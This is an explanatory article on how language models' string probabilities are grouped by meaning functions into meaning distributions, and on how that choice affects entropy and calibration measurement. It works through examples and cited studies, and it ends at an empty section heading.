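# Probability distributions over the meanings of generated text: one-to-one and many-to-one meaning functions

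## What does a language model assign probabilities to, and when is it calibrated?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. When a chatbot such as ChatGPT receives a question, its language model computes how probable each possible continuation is, and the chatbot produces one at random according to those probabilities. These are probabilities of particular wordings, but readers mostly care how likely an answer is to be right, whatever its exact words. To connect the two, researchers use a meaning function, a rule that assigns each generated text one meaning. A one-to-one meaning function gives every wording its own meaning, while a many-to-one function lets paraphrases share one. The choice of function affects the resulting probabilities and whether anyone should rely on them.

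### Tokens and strings

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. This list usually has roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token on the list comes next, and these next-token probabilities add up to one. One entry is a special marker that ends the text.

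Multiplying next-token probabilities gives the probability of a complete text. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France. With invented numbers, the model might put 0.25 on starting with "It", then 0.8 on "'s", then 0.9 on "Paris", and then 0.9 on stopping there. The probability of the complete answer "It's Paris" is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.16. In general,

$$P(s \mid q) = P(s_1 \mid q) \times P(s_2 \mid q, s_1) \times \cdots \times P(s_n \mid q, s_1, \ldots, s_{n-1})$$

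Here *q* is the question, *s* is the generated text, and *s<sub>1</sub>* to *s<sub>n</sub>* are its tokens in order. Each factor depends on the question and all earlier tokens. The end marker counts as a token. Without it, the product would be the probability that an answer *begins* with "It's Paris", which includes longer answers such as "It's Paris, of course". A string is a complete generated text, treated as a particular sequence of tokens.

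Long strings tend to have small probabilities because a string's probability is the product of its token probabilities. For example, a string of twenty tokens with probability 0.9 each has a probability of about 0.12. For this reason, researchers often take the *n*-th root of the product, where *n* is the number of tokens, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. This root is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and it helps when comparing strings of different lengths. However, it is not the probability of an event, and these means do not generally add up to one over all possible strings.

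The same letters can come from different token sequences. For example, "Paris" could be a single token, or "Par" followed by "is". Most current models define probabilities over token sequences rather than letters, as *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) explains, so the probability of a spelling is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that produce it. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated the error from scoring only the standard tokenization in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*. In most cases the log-likelihood changed by no more than 0.5%, though the gap was larger for text full of long, complex words. The error is small when nearly all the probability falls on the standard tokenization, which *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) reports is usually the case. For most purposes it is safe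 to treat a string as its spelling.

### Sampling and temperature

To produce text by sampling, the program draws one token at random, adds it to the text, recomputes the probabilities and draws again. Aboulalaâ compares each draw to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, where the length of each piece is the probability of its token. If the program draws from the model's unaltered probabilities, each string appears with the probability that the product formula gives it.

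In practice, operators often alter these probabilities. They usually do so with temperature, a positive number *T* that makes the distribution sharper or flatter. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the most probable token every time. Many chatbots also discard the least probable tokens before each draw. Counting samples therefore gives a reliable estimate of the model's own probabilities only when the temperature is 1 and this filtering is off.

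### Base models and further training

Developers first train a model to predict text. For each position in a huge collection of documents, the training procedure penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, then adjusts the model to reduce the penalty. A model with only this training is a base model. Its probabilities describe what text tends to look like, so it can give a popular misconception a high probability. As Aboulalaâ stresses, a high probability means that a string is typical, not that it is correct.

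Most people never use a base model. Developers usually train it further on examples of instructions and good responses. Human raters then judge responses, and more training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes this sequence for GPT-4, with reinforcement learning from human feedback as the second stage. More recently, developers have also used rewards that a computer can check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right. None of this later training aims mainly to predict ordinary text, and that matters for calibration.

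### Random variables and entropy

In probability theory, a random variable is a function on the outcomes of a chance process. For the roll of a fair die, one such function assigns each outcome the number on the upper face, which keeps all six outcomes distinct, each with probability 1/6. Another function assigns each outcome "even" or "odd". It merges the three even faces into one value, so the probability of "even" is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2. Generating a string is also a chance process, so a meaning function, which assigns each string a meaning, yields a probability distribution over meanings.

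Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The formula is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

with the result in bits. For "even" and "odd" at one half each, the entropy is 1 bit, the most that two outcomes can have. If someone loads the die so that it lands on an even number 90% of the time, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, and if it always lands on an even number the entropy is zero. The six faces of the fair die have an entropy of about 2.58 bits, so merging them into two groups took away more than half of the apparent uncertainty. Entropy also registers differences that the top probability misses. A distribution with two outcomes at 0.5 has the same top probability as one with a single outcome at 0.5 and five at 0.1, but the second has an entropy of about 2.16 bits.

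### Confidence calibration

Suppose each answer comes with a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 meant as the probability that the answer is correct. The confidences are calibrated if they match how often the answers are correct. In the classic example, it rains on about 30% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this requirement to work by the statistician Philip Dawid in 1982. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard version for neural networks. For every value *p*, the probability that a prediction is correct, given that its confidence is *p*, should equal *p*.

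Here are made-up results for 300 questions.

| Confidence | Answers given | Correct | Fraction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 90% | 100 | 72 | 72% |

The middle row is calibrated because 70 of the 100 answers given at 70% confidence are correct. This doesn't tell us which 70 are correct. Calibration is a property of a whole collection of answers, so it always depends on which questions are included.

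A reliability diagram plots the last column of the table against the first. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. The bottom row would fall well below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence, while a point above the diagonal would indicate underconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and fraction correct in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

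$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *B<sub>m</sub>* is the *m*-th of *M* bins, *N* is the number of answers, acc is the fraction correct and conf is the average confidence. For the table, the gaps are 0, 0 and 0.18, so the ECE is 0.06. The ECE depends on where the researcher draws the bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that it is statistically biased. A system could also get an ECE of zero simply by giving each of the 300 answers a confidence of 64%, the fraction that are correct overall.

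### Discrimination

That system would be calibrated but nearly useless, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination, and it is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The system that assigns 64% to every answer gets 0.5.

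Conversely, confidence scores can perfectly separate correct answers from wrong ones and still be badly calibrated. Imagine ten answers, five correct with a confidence of 0.99 and five wrong with a confidence of 0.95. Every correct answer outranks every wrong one, so AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, is 1. But the answers at 95% confidence are never right, and the ECE is 0.48. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) complain that earlier work on uncertainty over meanings mostly reported discrimination and left calibration out.

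Which property matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to send the least certain tenth of answers to a human reviewer only needs a good ranking. Someone who weighs harms against benefits needs the confidence itself to be accurate. For example, Kalai and colleagues propose exams in which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. With *t* at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. The answers in the table's bottom row have a confidence of 90%, but only 72% are correct, so they would average 0.72 − 0.28 × 3 = −0.12 points, which is worse than the 0 points for "I don't know".

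### When are the probabilities calibrated?

Neural networks are not automatically calibrated. Guo and colleagues found that larger image classifiers were more accurate than older, smaller ones but also more overconfident. Base language models are better calibrated, at least for single tokens, and Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect this. Suppose the strings to which a model assigns more than some threshold probability receive 30% of its total probability but make up only 25% of real text. Then scaling their probabilities down a little would reduce the training penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that the size of the mismatch equals the slope of the penalty with respect to this rescaling, so a model at a minimum of the penalty has no mismatch. The argument covers one threshold at a time, which is weaker than a low ECE. It also concerns agreement with the text, which can differ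 from the facts.

The best-known evidence is a pair of plots from OpenAI's work on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, where the answer is A, B, C or D, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were correct, but they no longer did after reinforcement learning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several other studies that found the same pattern. It also cites a possible cause, which is that the reward models used to score responses during training often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct.

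Some of this damage looks repairable. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a model trained on human feedback appeared badly miscalibrated, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tasks. This suggests that the training mostly sharpened the probabilities and left much of the information in them intact. The same paper warns that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

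*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found poor calibration on a set of mathematical reasoning benchmarks. Every model tested had an ECE above 0.3, nearly always through overconfidence, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards made calibration worse. This does not contradict the GPT-4 plots, because choosing a letter is a very different task from working through a problem, but it does show that we can infer little from those plots about other tasks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through developers' technical reports and model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

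Even where next-token calibration holds, it only helps if a single token carries the whole answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose these strings have probabilities of 0.45, 0.16 and 0.20. All three give the same answer, so together they give it a probability of 0.81, but a reader who took the highest single figure as the model's confidence would conclude that the answer was more likely wrong than right.

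## How does a meaning function turn string probabilities into meaning probabilities?

Adding the probabilities of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" gave 0.81 as the probability of the answer Paris. The same addition works for any question and any rule that assigns each string one meaning.

### The general rule

Let *x* be the question (*q* in the product formula above) and let *S* be the string the model generates. The meaning function *f* takes *x* and *S* and returns the meaning *M* = *f*(*x*, *S*). *S* and *M* are random variables.

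The model expresses a meaning *m* exactly when it generates one of the strings that *f* assigns to *m*. Together these strings are the meaning class of *m*. Each run produces only one string, so the strings in a class are mutually exclusive outcomes, and the probability of the class is the sum of their probabilities:

$$P(m \mid x) = \sum_{s \,:\, f(x,s)=m} P(s \mid x)$$

The probabilities of all the meanings form the meaning distribution. They add up to one because *f* puts every string in exactly one class, so each string's probability counts once. Mathematicians call the meaning distribution the pushforward of the string distribution.

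If *f* is one-to-one, each class contains one string and each sum has one term, so the function relabels the strings without changing their probabilities. If *f* is many-to-one, at least one class contains several strings, and their probabilities add. The meaning confidence (the probability of the most probable meaning) is never lower than the probability of the most probable string, because the class containing that string has at least as much probability as the string. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, draw the same distinction using the terms "syntactic equality", where two answers count as equal only if their tokens match, and "hard clustering", where each string belongs to exactly one group.

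Dixon (2026) gives a medical example in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*. A model reads a patient's record and recommends what to do next. Two prompts contain the same record and the same question, but the question is worded differently in each. The function *f* assigns "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" the same meaning.

| | "Urgent review" | "Immediate escalation" | "Routine follow-up" | Meaning: urgent | Meaning: routine |
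|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Second prompt | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Under the first prompt, "urgent review" is the most probable string. Under the second, it is the least probable, and the other two tie. The meaning distribution is the same under both prompts, but Dixon chose the numbers to produce this result. A real change of prompt can shift probability between meanings as well as among strings with the same meaning.

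The formula does not require *f* to be sensible. Nakkiran and colleagues, who call *f* a collapsing function, allow it to be any function of the question and the string, so even grouping answers by their first letter would give a valid probability distribution. As Dixon notes, the distribution is unique only for a given function. Two people with defensible but different views on which answers are equivalent can therefore get different probabilities from the same model and prompt.

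In practice, a meaning function can merge only a few strings. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) studies how models handle words that a prompt has redefined. To estimate the probability that a model's next word is, for example, "chair", it takes four versions of the word, with and without a capital letter and with and without a space in front, and adds the probabilities of the distinct tokens that begin them. This merges variants in capitalization and spacing but not synonyms. If the model splits a word into several tokens, the sum would also count other words that begin with the same token.

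### Why the function needs the question

*f* takes the question as an input because the same string can mean different things after different questions. For example, "Yes" means that Paris is the capital if the question is "Is Paris the capital of France?", but that Lyon is the capital if the question is "Is Lyon the capital of France?" A function of the string alone would have to put both answers in one class.

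Whether two strings are paraphrases also depends on the question they answer. *Designing Statistical Language Learners* (Lauer, 1995), an early thesis on probability distributions over meanings, lists "I'm fine", "Well, thank you", "Not bad" and "Pretty good" as answers to "How are you?" that have essentially the same meaning. "Not bad" and "Well, thank you" are not paraphrases as answers to "How was the film?", because only "Not bad" makes sense there.

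Which strings count as equivalent also depends on the purpose of the analysis. Herbold and Lemmerich mention "Edinburgh" and "Edinborough" as two spellings that an analyst might treat as equivalent. This is reasonable when testing whether the model can name the capital of Scotland, but not when testing its spelling.

### Strings that fit none of the meanings

A model can also generate strings that express none of the meanings under consideration. It might answer the question about the patient with a refusal, a remark about the weather or half a sentence. *f* assigns these strings to a residual class so that the meaning probabilities still add up to one. Dixon calls this class the "unexpressed" state and uses it for irrelevant, ambiguous and out-of-scope phrases.

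In a longer version of the example, "urgent review" has a probability of 0.45, "immediate escalation" 0.15, "routine follow-up" 0.25, "insufficient information" 0.10, and all other responses 0.05. The urgent meaning again gets 0.60. Whoever defines *f* has to decide whether "insufficient information" is a separate meaning or part of the residual class, and the decision can affect the other probabilities. Dixon removes the residual class and rescales the remaining probabilities before a later calibration step. The urgent meaning then rises to 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, if "insufficient information" counts as a meaning, and to 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71, if it does not.

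Dixon sensibly reports the removed probability separately. If the urgent meaning had a probability of only 0.06 and the routine meaning 0.04, rescaling would turn these into 0.60 and 0.40, the same as in the table, even though nine responses in ten expressed neither. Dixon also warns against treating unseen strings as impossible. Commercial services often return only the most probable tokens at each position, so the probability of many strings is unknown.

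Researchers must also decide whether to pool the leftover strings at all. In *Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software*, Baldonado, Bonomo-Braberman and Braberman (2025) had a model translate descriptions of short programs into formal specifications, then grouped the specifications that a logic solver found equivalent. Some outputs broke the rules of the formal language and so had no meaning in it. The researchers gave each of these its own class, noting that pooling them could make the distributions look more concentrated.

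Pooling the invalid outputs could also change which meaning is most probable. Suppose one valid specification has a probability of 0.35, ten different invalid outputs have 0.04 each, and the remaining 0.25 is spread over other valid specifications. The valid specification with 0.35 is the most probable meaning if the invalid outputs are kept separate, but pooling them makes "invalid" the most probable, at 0.40. Keeping them separate is better for choosing which specification to use, while pooling is better for finding out how often the system fails.

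### Uncertainty about meaning and uncertainty about wording

A many-to-one function splits the model's uncertainty into two parts: which meaning it will express, and which words it will use to express it. The probability of a string is the probability of its meaning times the probability of that wording given the meaning. Under the first prompt in the table, for example, three quarters of the probability of the urgent meaning falls on "urgent review", and 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. In general, for any string *s* with meaning *m*,

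$$P(s \mid x) = P(m \mid x)\,P(s \mid m, x)$$

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over all strings, as entropy does, gives, for a fixed question,

$$H(S) = H(M) + H(S \mid M)$$

Here *H*(*S*) is the entropy of the strings, and *H*(*M*) is the entropy of the meaning distribution, or semantic entropy. *H*(*S* | *M*) is the entropy of the wording within each class, averaged over the classes by probability. The identity holds because *M* is a function of *S*, so knowing the string leaves no uncertainty about the meaning. It holds for any other function of the string too. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) applies it to length, splitting the entropy of a text into the entropy of its length and the entropy of the text given its length.

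The figures for the medical example are below. They use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| | Strings | Meanings | Wording within meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1.010 | 0.673 | 0.337 |
| Second prompt | 1.055 | 0.673 | 0.382 |

For the first prompt, the routine meaning has only one wording and contributes nothing to the last column. The urgent meaning has two wordings in the proportions 0.75 and 0.25, which have an entropy of 0.562 nats, so it contributes 0.60 × 0.562 = 0.337. The entropy over strings is slightly higher for the second prompt, entirely because of wording. Someone who looked only at the strings would mistake this for less certainty about the meaning.

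The identity also implies that merging can never increase entropy and leaves it unchanged only if each meaning has one possible wording. A model that chooses evenly among a thousand wordings of one answer has a string entropy of 6.91 nats and a semantic entropy of zero. Longer answers allow a larger gap between the two entropies, because the maximum entropy of a string grows in proportion to its length, as *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* explains. With only two possible meanings, semantic entropy cannot exceed 0.693 nats, however long the answers are.

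### When merging changes the winner

The most probable string does not always have the most probable meaning, although it usually did in the examples so far. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Rome" a probability of 0.35, "Paris" 0.30, "It's Paris" 0.25, and other strings a total of 0.10. "Rome" is the most probable string, but Paris is the most probable meaning, because its two strings total 0.55. Even if all the other strings meant Rome, that meaning would reach only 0.45. A one-to-one function favours meanings that have one standard wording over meanings whose probability is divided among several wordings.

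This problem drew attention when researchers began to give language models multiple-choice tests. They commonly computed the probability of each option after the question and picked the most probable one. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out that an option competes for probability with every other way of saying the same thing, including unlisted ones. In one example, the model must choose what a human should use to submerge himself in water from four options: "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may well put most of its probability on "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed, and leave little for "Whirlpool bath". They also report that OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly preferred "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but preferred "Canada" when the other option was "U.S. of A."

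Adding up the paraphrases would solve the problem, but nobody has a complete list of them. Holtzman and colleagues instead divided the probability of each option by its probability after a short, uninformative piece of the prompt:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

For a question that begins "The bar closed because", *x*<sub>domain</sub> is the word "because". The score measures how many times more probable the option *y* is after the full question than after *x*<sub>domain</sub> alone, so a phrase is not penalized merely for being rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.01 after the full question and 0.0001 after *x*<sub>domain</sub>, while "Puddle" has 0.03 and 0.003. "Puddle" is more probable after the full question, but its score is only 10, while "Whirlpool bath" has a score of 100.

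The correction often helped. Across 16 test sets and eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, it was the most accurate method, or tied for it, on 62.5% to 87% of the test sets, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. But on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick a plausible continuation of a passage, it lowered the same model's accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%. Averaging the log-probability over the length of the option instead raised accuracy to 77.2%.

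To test whether competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in a dataset of causes and effects. One original question compared the probabilities of "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". The reversed version compared the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" with its probability after "It was 3 AM so". The model then scores the same string each time, so the two causes no longer compete with other wordings for probability. In one example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the log-probability of the original continuation from about −16 to about −20, making it roughly 55 times less probable, although either time explains the closure equally well. In the reversed version, the change made almost no difference.

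Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition was the main reason raw probabilities did worse than corrected ones. Their accuracy figures only partly support this. If competition had been lowering the accuracy of raw probabilities, reversing the questions should have raised it. It did for four of the eight models, but it made no difference for one and lowered accuracy for three, including the two largest. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

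### How much competition can matter

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to limit the possible effect of competition without listing any paraphrases. They add up the probabilities of the listed options and subtract the total from one. What remains is the most that unlisted paraphrases could contribute. If the remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options, competition cannot have changed the winner:

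$$1 - \sum_{y} P(y \mid x) < P(y_1 \mid x) - P(y_2 \mid x)$$

The sum runs over the listed options, and *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> are the two most probable. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is less than the gap of 0.20, so even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that meaning would reach only 0.45. If the only options are "Rome" at 0.35 and "Paris" at 0.30, as in the example above, the remainder is 0.35 and the gap is only 0.05. Competition could then change which meaning is most probable, and in that example it does.

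Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The total probability of the options rose to nearly 100% when the prompt listed them with letters and included one worked example, and the model answered with a letter. With two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the predictions made by models trained to follow instructions.

This did not always make the models more accurate. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the rank correlation between accuracy and the total probability of the options was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, an instruction-trained model from Google. For curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 base models, the correlation was −0.84, and it did best with prompts that left most of the probability on strings other than the options.

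On average, showing the models only the options, without the question, raised the options' total probability on MMLU from about 0 to 67%, but raised accuracy by only 6 percentage points. Showing the question added 3 points to the total probability and 12 points to accuracy. Listing the options mostly teaches a model which strings are acceptable, but its accuracy depends on how it divides probability among the meanings. A new prompt can also make that division worse.

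In these tests, the correction by Holtzman and colleagues raised accuracy when the prompt did not list the options, but generally lowered it for the two strongest models. Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that the correction's scores can exceed one, so they are not probabilities. The correction may pick the right option, but unlike the meaning distribution, it does not give the probability of the model's answer.

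These models are long out of date, but competition is still a problem in later work. In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict text from right to left, which let them score the question given each answer, as in the reversed test. This beat ordinary left-to-right scoring on 4 of 11 multiple-choice benchmarks and lost on the other 7. They give "dog" and "puppy" as an example of words that divide probability between them, but they conclude that competition cannot fully explain the results, since reverse scoring should then have won consistently. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) still lists competition among the hazards of comparing probabilities, and deals with it by keeping formatting consistent and trying several answer formats.

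Baldonado and colleagues' study of formal specifications comes closer to testing merging itself. They ran Gemini 1.5 Flash 30 times on each of 62 program descriptions. The most common meaning was correct for 49 descriptions, while a single output at temperature zero was correct for 47. In some cases the single output was wrong although most of the 30 had the right meaning. The net gain is small, and part of it may come from sampling many times rather than from merging. Merging cannot correct errors when most outputs share the same wrong meaning, and for 6 of the 62 descriptions at least half did.

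### Ambiguous strings

Some strings have two meanings, and a meaning function can keep only one of them. Suppose someone asks when a report is due, and the model answers "3 April" with probability 0.40, "4 March" with probability 0.20, and "03/04" with probability 0.40. British readers usually read "03/04" as 3 April, and American readers usually read it as 4 March. If the question does not indicate the convention, no meaning function can treat "03/04" satisfactorily.

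| Treatment of "03/04" | 3 April | 4 March | Residual class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 April | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Always 4 March | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Residual class | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Half each | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

Only the first three rows come from a meaning function. The last requires a probability distribution over the interpretations of each string:

$$P(m \mid x) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid x)\,P(m \mid x, s)$$

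The new factor is the probability that a reader who sees the question *x* and the answer *s* takes the answer to mean *m*. A meaning function is the special case in which this factor is always 0 or 1. The entropy identity changes as well, because knowing the string no longer settles the meaning:

$$H(S) + H(M \mid S) = H(M) + H(S \mid M)$$

Semantic entropy can exceed string entropy when a string can have more than one meaning. A model that always answers "03/04" has a string entropy of zero, but if readers are evenly divided between March 4 and April 3, the semantic entropy is 0.693 nats.

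Lauer already treated the relation between strings and meanings as many-to-many in the 1990s. One example is "Moles feed on insects", where a mole could be a small mammal or the chemist's unit of quantity. Lauer's theory runs in the opposite direction from a meaning function. It starts with the probability that a speaker in a given context intends each meaning, and divides that probability equally among all the strings that could express it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a meaning given a string is then proportional to

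$$\frac{P(m)}{n_m}$$

for every meaning that the string can express, where *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number of strings that can express *m*. In an encyclopedia article about animals, a statement about what mammals eat is far more likely than one about what units of quantity eat, so the first reading wins. Lauer concedes that counterexamples to the equal division are easy to find. "United States" and "U.S. of A." are one, since the first is far more common.

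In a framework for modern language models, Herbold and Lemmerich treat the prompt, the output and the interpretation as a sequence of three random variables, each depending on the ones before it. The interpreter can be a person or another language model, and two interpreters may disagree, so a meaning distribution that includes this step reflects both the model and its interpreters. They note that researchers have not yet examined how uncertainty about prompts and outputs carries over into people's or models' judgments of those outputs.

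### What merging discards

The probabilities of individual wordings cannot be recovered after merging. A probability of 0.60 for the urgent meaning could be the sum of 0.45 and 0.15 or of 0.20 and 0.40. *H*(*S* | *M*) measures how much information about the wording is lost, but not whether anyone will need it later. For example, a program that accepts only one-word answers will accept "Paris" and reject "It's Paris", even though they mean the same thing.

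The loss can also matter when new evidence arrives. Dixon (2026), in *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus*, imagines two reports on financial markets. Both lead to probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three states of the market, from favourable to unfavourable. The first report is optimistic because inflation is falling, the second because companies are earning more. Adding the sentence "inflation unexpectedly rises" to both may undermine the first much more than the second. Suppose the probability of the favourable state falls to 0.3 for the first report and 0.5 for the second. A rule that uses only the three original probabilities must give the same new value for both, so it will be wrong by at least 0.1 for one of them.

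Dixon infers from this that it is safe to update a merged summary on its own only if any two texts that share a summary would still share one after every change that might be made to them. Otherwise, the summary needs more detail, such as separate classes for optimism based on inflation and optimism based on earnings. An analyst who does not know what later steps will require can keep the original strings and their probabilities and apply a different meaning function for each use.

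## How does the choice of meaning function change calibration?

Two analysts who apply different meaning functions to the same strings can get different confidences from the same model. Both sets of confidences can be calibrated, because the meaning function also determines which answers count as correct.

### Calibration relative to a meaning function

To measure calibration, researchers need questions with known answers. A dataset normally provides a reference answer to each question as a string, such as "Paris", so researchers need a rule for when the model's answer agrees with it. With a meaning function, an answer is correct if the function assigns it the same meaning as the reference.

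Nakkiran and colleagues build this rule into their definition of calibration. They apply one function *f* both to the strings that the model generates and to the reference. Let *r* be the reference answer to question *x*, let *m*<sub>top</sub> be the model's most probable meaning, and let *C* be the probability of that meaning, which is the meaning confidence. The model is calibrated relative to *f* if, for every value *p* that *C* takes,

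$$P\bigl(f(x,r) = m_{\text{top}} \mid C = p\bigr) = p$$

If a model is calibrated, its most probable meaning matches the reference's meaning on 70% of the questions where its meaning confidence *C* is 70%. If the meaning function *f* is one-to-one, *C* is the probability of the most probable string, and the reference has to match that string exactly.

This definition uses the meaning function twice, to compute the confidence and to test correctness. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also define both in terms of meanings in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. They stress that the confidence alone measures only how much the model's answers agree with one another. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a confidence of 1, and the error can be detected only by comparing its answers with reference answers.

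### Four ways to pair confidence with correctness

Suppose a model gives three wordings of one answer probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, and gives a rival answer the remaining 0.20. Suppose also that, over many such questions, the reference answer matches each of these four outputs at a rate equal to its probability.

A one-to-one function gives a confidence of 0.40, and a many-to-one function that merges the three wordings gives 0.80. A researcher can score the model's top answer by exact match or by meaning, so there are four combinations of meaning function and scoring method.

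| Confidence taken from | Correct if | Confidence | Fraction correct | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top string | Strings match exactly | 0.40 | 0.40 | Calibrated |
| Top meaning | Meanings match | 0.80 | 0.80 | Calibrated |
| Top string | Meanings match | 0.40 | 0.80 | Underconfident by 0.40 |
| Top meaning | Strings match exactly | 0.80 | 0.40 | Overconfident by 0.40 |

All four rows describe the same model with the same probabilities. The gap of 0.40 in the last two rows is the total probability of the second and third wordings, which only one side of the comparison includes. The gap comes from this mismatch and is not evidence of a fault in the model.

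Lowering the temperature to correct the apparent underconfidence in the third row would make a calibrated model overconfident. If each answer were a single token, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the string confidence from 0.40 to 0.53, but it would also raise the meaning confidence from 0.80 to 0.87, while the answer would still be right 80% of the time.

These figures apply to the model's most probable answer, which a user may not see. A chatbot that sampled its answers would give the rival answer 20% of the time and would agree with the reference in meaning on 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 68% of the questions.

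The example also makes the strong assumption that the references follow the model's frequencies. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) explains that matching how people write, matching how often events happen and giving the best response can require different probabilities.

Mismatched pairs can easily arise because researchers often choose the test of correctness separately from the confidence measure. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) lists three kinds of test in recent use. The first counts the words an answer shares with the reference, as ROUGE scores do, the second compares numerical representations of the two texts, and the third asks a language model to judge. Word-overlap scores also need a threshold above which an answer counts as correct, and the thresholds listed for one version of ROUGE range from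 0.1 to 1.0. If a researcher computes confidence over meanings but scores answers by word overlap, a correct answer in unexpected words may be marked wrong, which is a milder form of the mismatch in the table's last row.

In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) show that OpenAI's Codex was well calibrated when it predicted single tokens of code and a prediction counted as correct only if it matched the original token exactly. They also had models complete whole lines, and checked the completions by running the program's tests. Among completions with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed.

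This looks like overconfidence, whereas string confidence scored by meaning should look underconfident. The difference arises because an average token probability is usually much higher than the probability of the whole line. The average is therefore not a probability under either meaning function, and there was little reason to expect it to match the rate at which programs pass their tests.

### Calibration under one function does not imply it under another

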